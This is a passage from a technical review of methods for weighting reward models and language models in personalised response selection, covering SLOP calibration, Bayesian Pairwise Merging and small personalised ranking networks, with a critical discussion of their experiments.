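HyRe fits its weights to choices between given pairs. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit theirs to the quality of what the system selects. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) gives response y a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_i ω_i s_i(x,y)),

where each score s_i is either a reward or a language model's log-probability. The weights ω_i can have any sign and needn't sum to 1, so their overall size controls how strongly the pool favours the top response.

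To calibrate the ensemble, the system samples many responses to each of 200 prompts, and a checker marks the correct ones. Gradient ascent then adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward of the responses the ensemble would select. This penalises a reward model for errors that affect the selection but not for errors near the bottom of the ranking, whereas pairwise accuracy counts both equally.

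One experiment used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward model that favored a wrong answer at a chosen rate. The language model alone was right 63.4% of the time. As the reward model became less reliable, calibration shifted weight back to the language model, so combined accuracy declined gradually. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its weight became negative and its errors became useful, which HyRe's non-negative weights don't allow.

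The other experiment combined four small language models on school mathematics problems, using each model's average log-probability per token as its score. Calibrated weights usually selected better answers than best-of-N on the unweighted sum of the four scores, except when the strongest model wrote the candidates. In that case, all the methods were within a few points of each other. The models' accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 81.5%, so the weights had large differences in ability to correct for.

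None of the four scores came from a reward model, though, and the checker had to mark every candidate for 200 problems. That works for mathematics, but no user would rate thousands of responses. SLOP therefore shows that calibrated weights can guard against a bad reward model, but not that a few personal labels are enough to calibrate them.

### Using the weights to build a model

Best-of-N can only select from responses that the language model has generated. The weights inferred from a user's choices can instead determine which language model generates the response. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM). BPM extends Rewarded Soups, which averages language models that were each fine-tuned for one objective.

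BPM starts with a library of 16 to 29 such models, depending on the task. It standardises each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates because of its scale. For each pair of responses that a user has compared, it calculates the difference in every standardised reward and divides all the differences by the largest one, which keeps their proportions but discards their size. It then infers a probability distribution over the user's reward weights, using a Bradley-Terry model with an unknown temperature, and uses the average of that distribution as the coefficients for merging the models. The coefficients are equal before the user has made any comparisons, and each comparison moves them away from equality.

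Language models simulated the users. With 100 comparisons from each user, BPM's responses beat the equal merge's in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. The first two figures are far larger than any gain from reweighting heads in best-of-N. However, the same language model both supplied the comparisons and judged the results.

Shen, Wu and colleagues also compared users with each other, to test whether a model fitted to one user's feedback was simply better for everyone. In six pairs of simulated users, each user preferred the model fitted to their own choices over the one fitted to the other user's. A small trial with people showed the same pattern. These results are better evidence of personalisation than a high average win rate.

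BPM also beat a best-of-8 system that fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and selected from the equal merge's responses. This is consistent with the idea that the candidates limit what selection can achieve, though eight is a small number of candidates. The Bayesian part seems less important for quality, since the simulated users often preferred the responses produced when the coefficients were fitted by maximum likelihood. However, those coefficients varied more from one sample of feedback to another.

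The gain requires a large one-time effort, since someone must first train the whole library by reinforcement learning. Merging models with a user's reward weights is also not guaranteed to give the best model for that user, although BPM's optimality result assumes that it does.

### Personalised and general reward models as selectors

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) compares selectors on the same pools of responses. It uses nine datasets in which a person had already written the text the language model was asked to produce, such as a title, an answer or an explanation of why a product suits them. It measures quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the person's wording a response reproduces in the same order.

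When responses were selected using the measure itself, the best response kept improving as N grew, so the language model was already generating well-matched responses. Selecting with four general reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters achieved only a small part of that gain. Their results levelled off almost immediately, and some declined as N grew. The four included Skywork-Reward-V2, the plain Bradley-Terry model that did so well on RewardBench, and ArmoRM, whose 19 heads did not visibly prevent the problem, presumably because its weights depend on the prompt and not on the person.

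Ma, Zhang and Zhao then trained a small ranking network with 1 to 30 million parameters. It takes three vectors that the language model has already computed, for the question, the user's history and the candidate response, and outputs one score. The network selected better responses than all four general reward models on every dataset, and its selections kept improving as N increased.

General reward models learn what makes a response good for most people, which helps little when every candidate is fluent and on topic. Unlike the general models, the small network was also trained on the measure used to test it. It also beat them on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, but a response can match someone's wording without being the one they would prefer. When the researchers fine-tuned the best general reward model on the same data, it overtook the small network. Much of the original gap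 was therefore due to training data, as it was for MiCRo.

The comparison also doesn't separate learning about a person from learning about a kind of text. A selector could score well by learning how titles on a particular site are usually written, regardless of who wrote them. Giving the network another user's history would measure how much it relies on information about the individual.

The ranking network has a single head and takes the user's history as input, so the study supports personalised selection but not ensembles specifically. The researchers could construct labelled comparisons for each user only for the product explanations. There, the network used none of the labels but matched personalised reward models including LoRe and PReF, which combine several learned scores with weights fitted to those labels.
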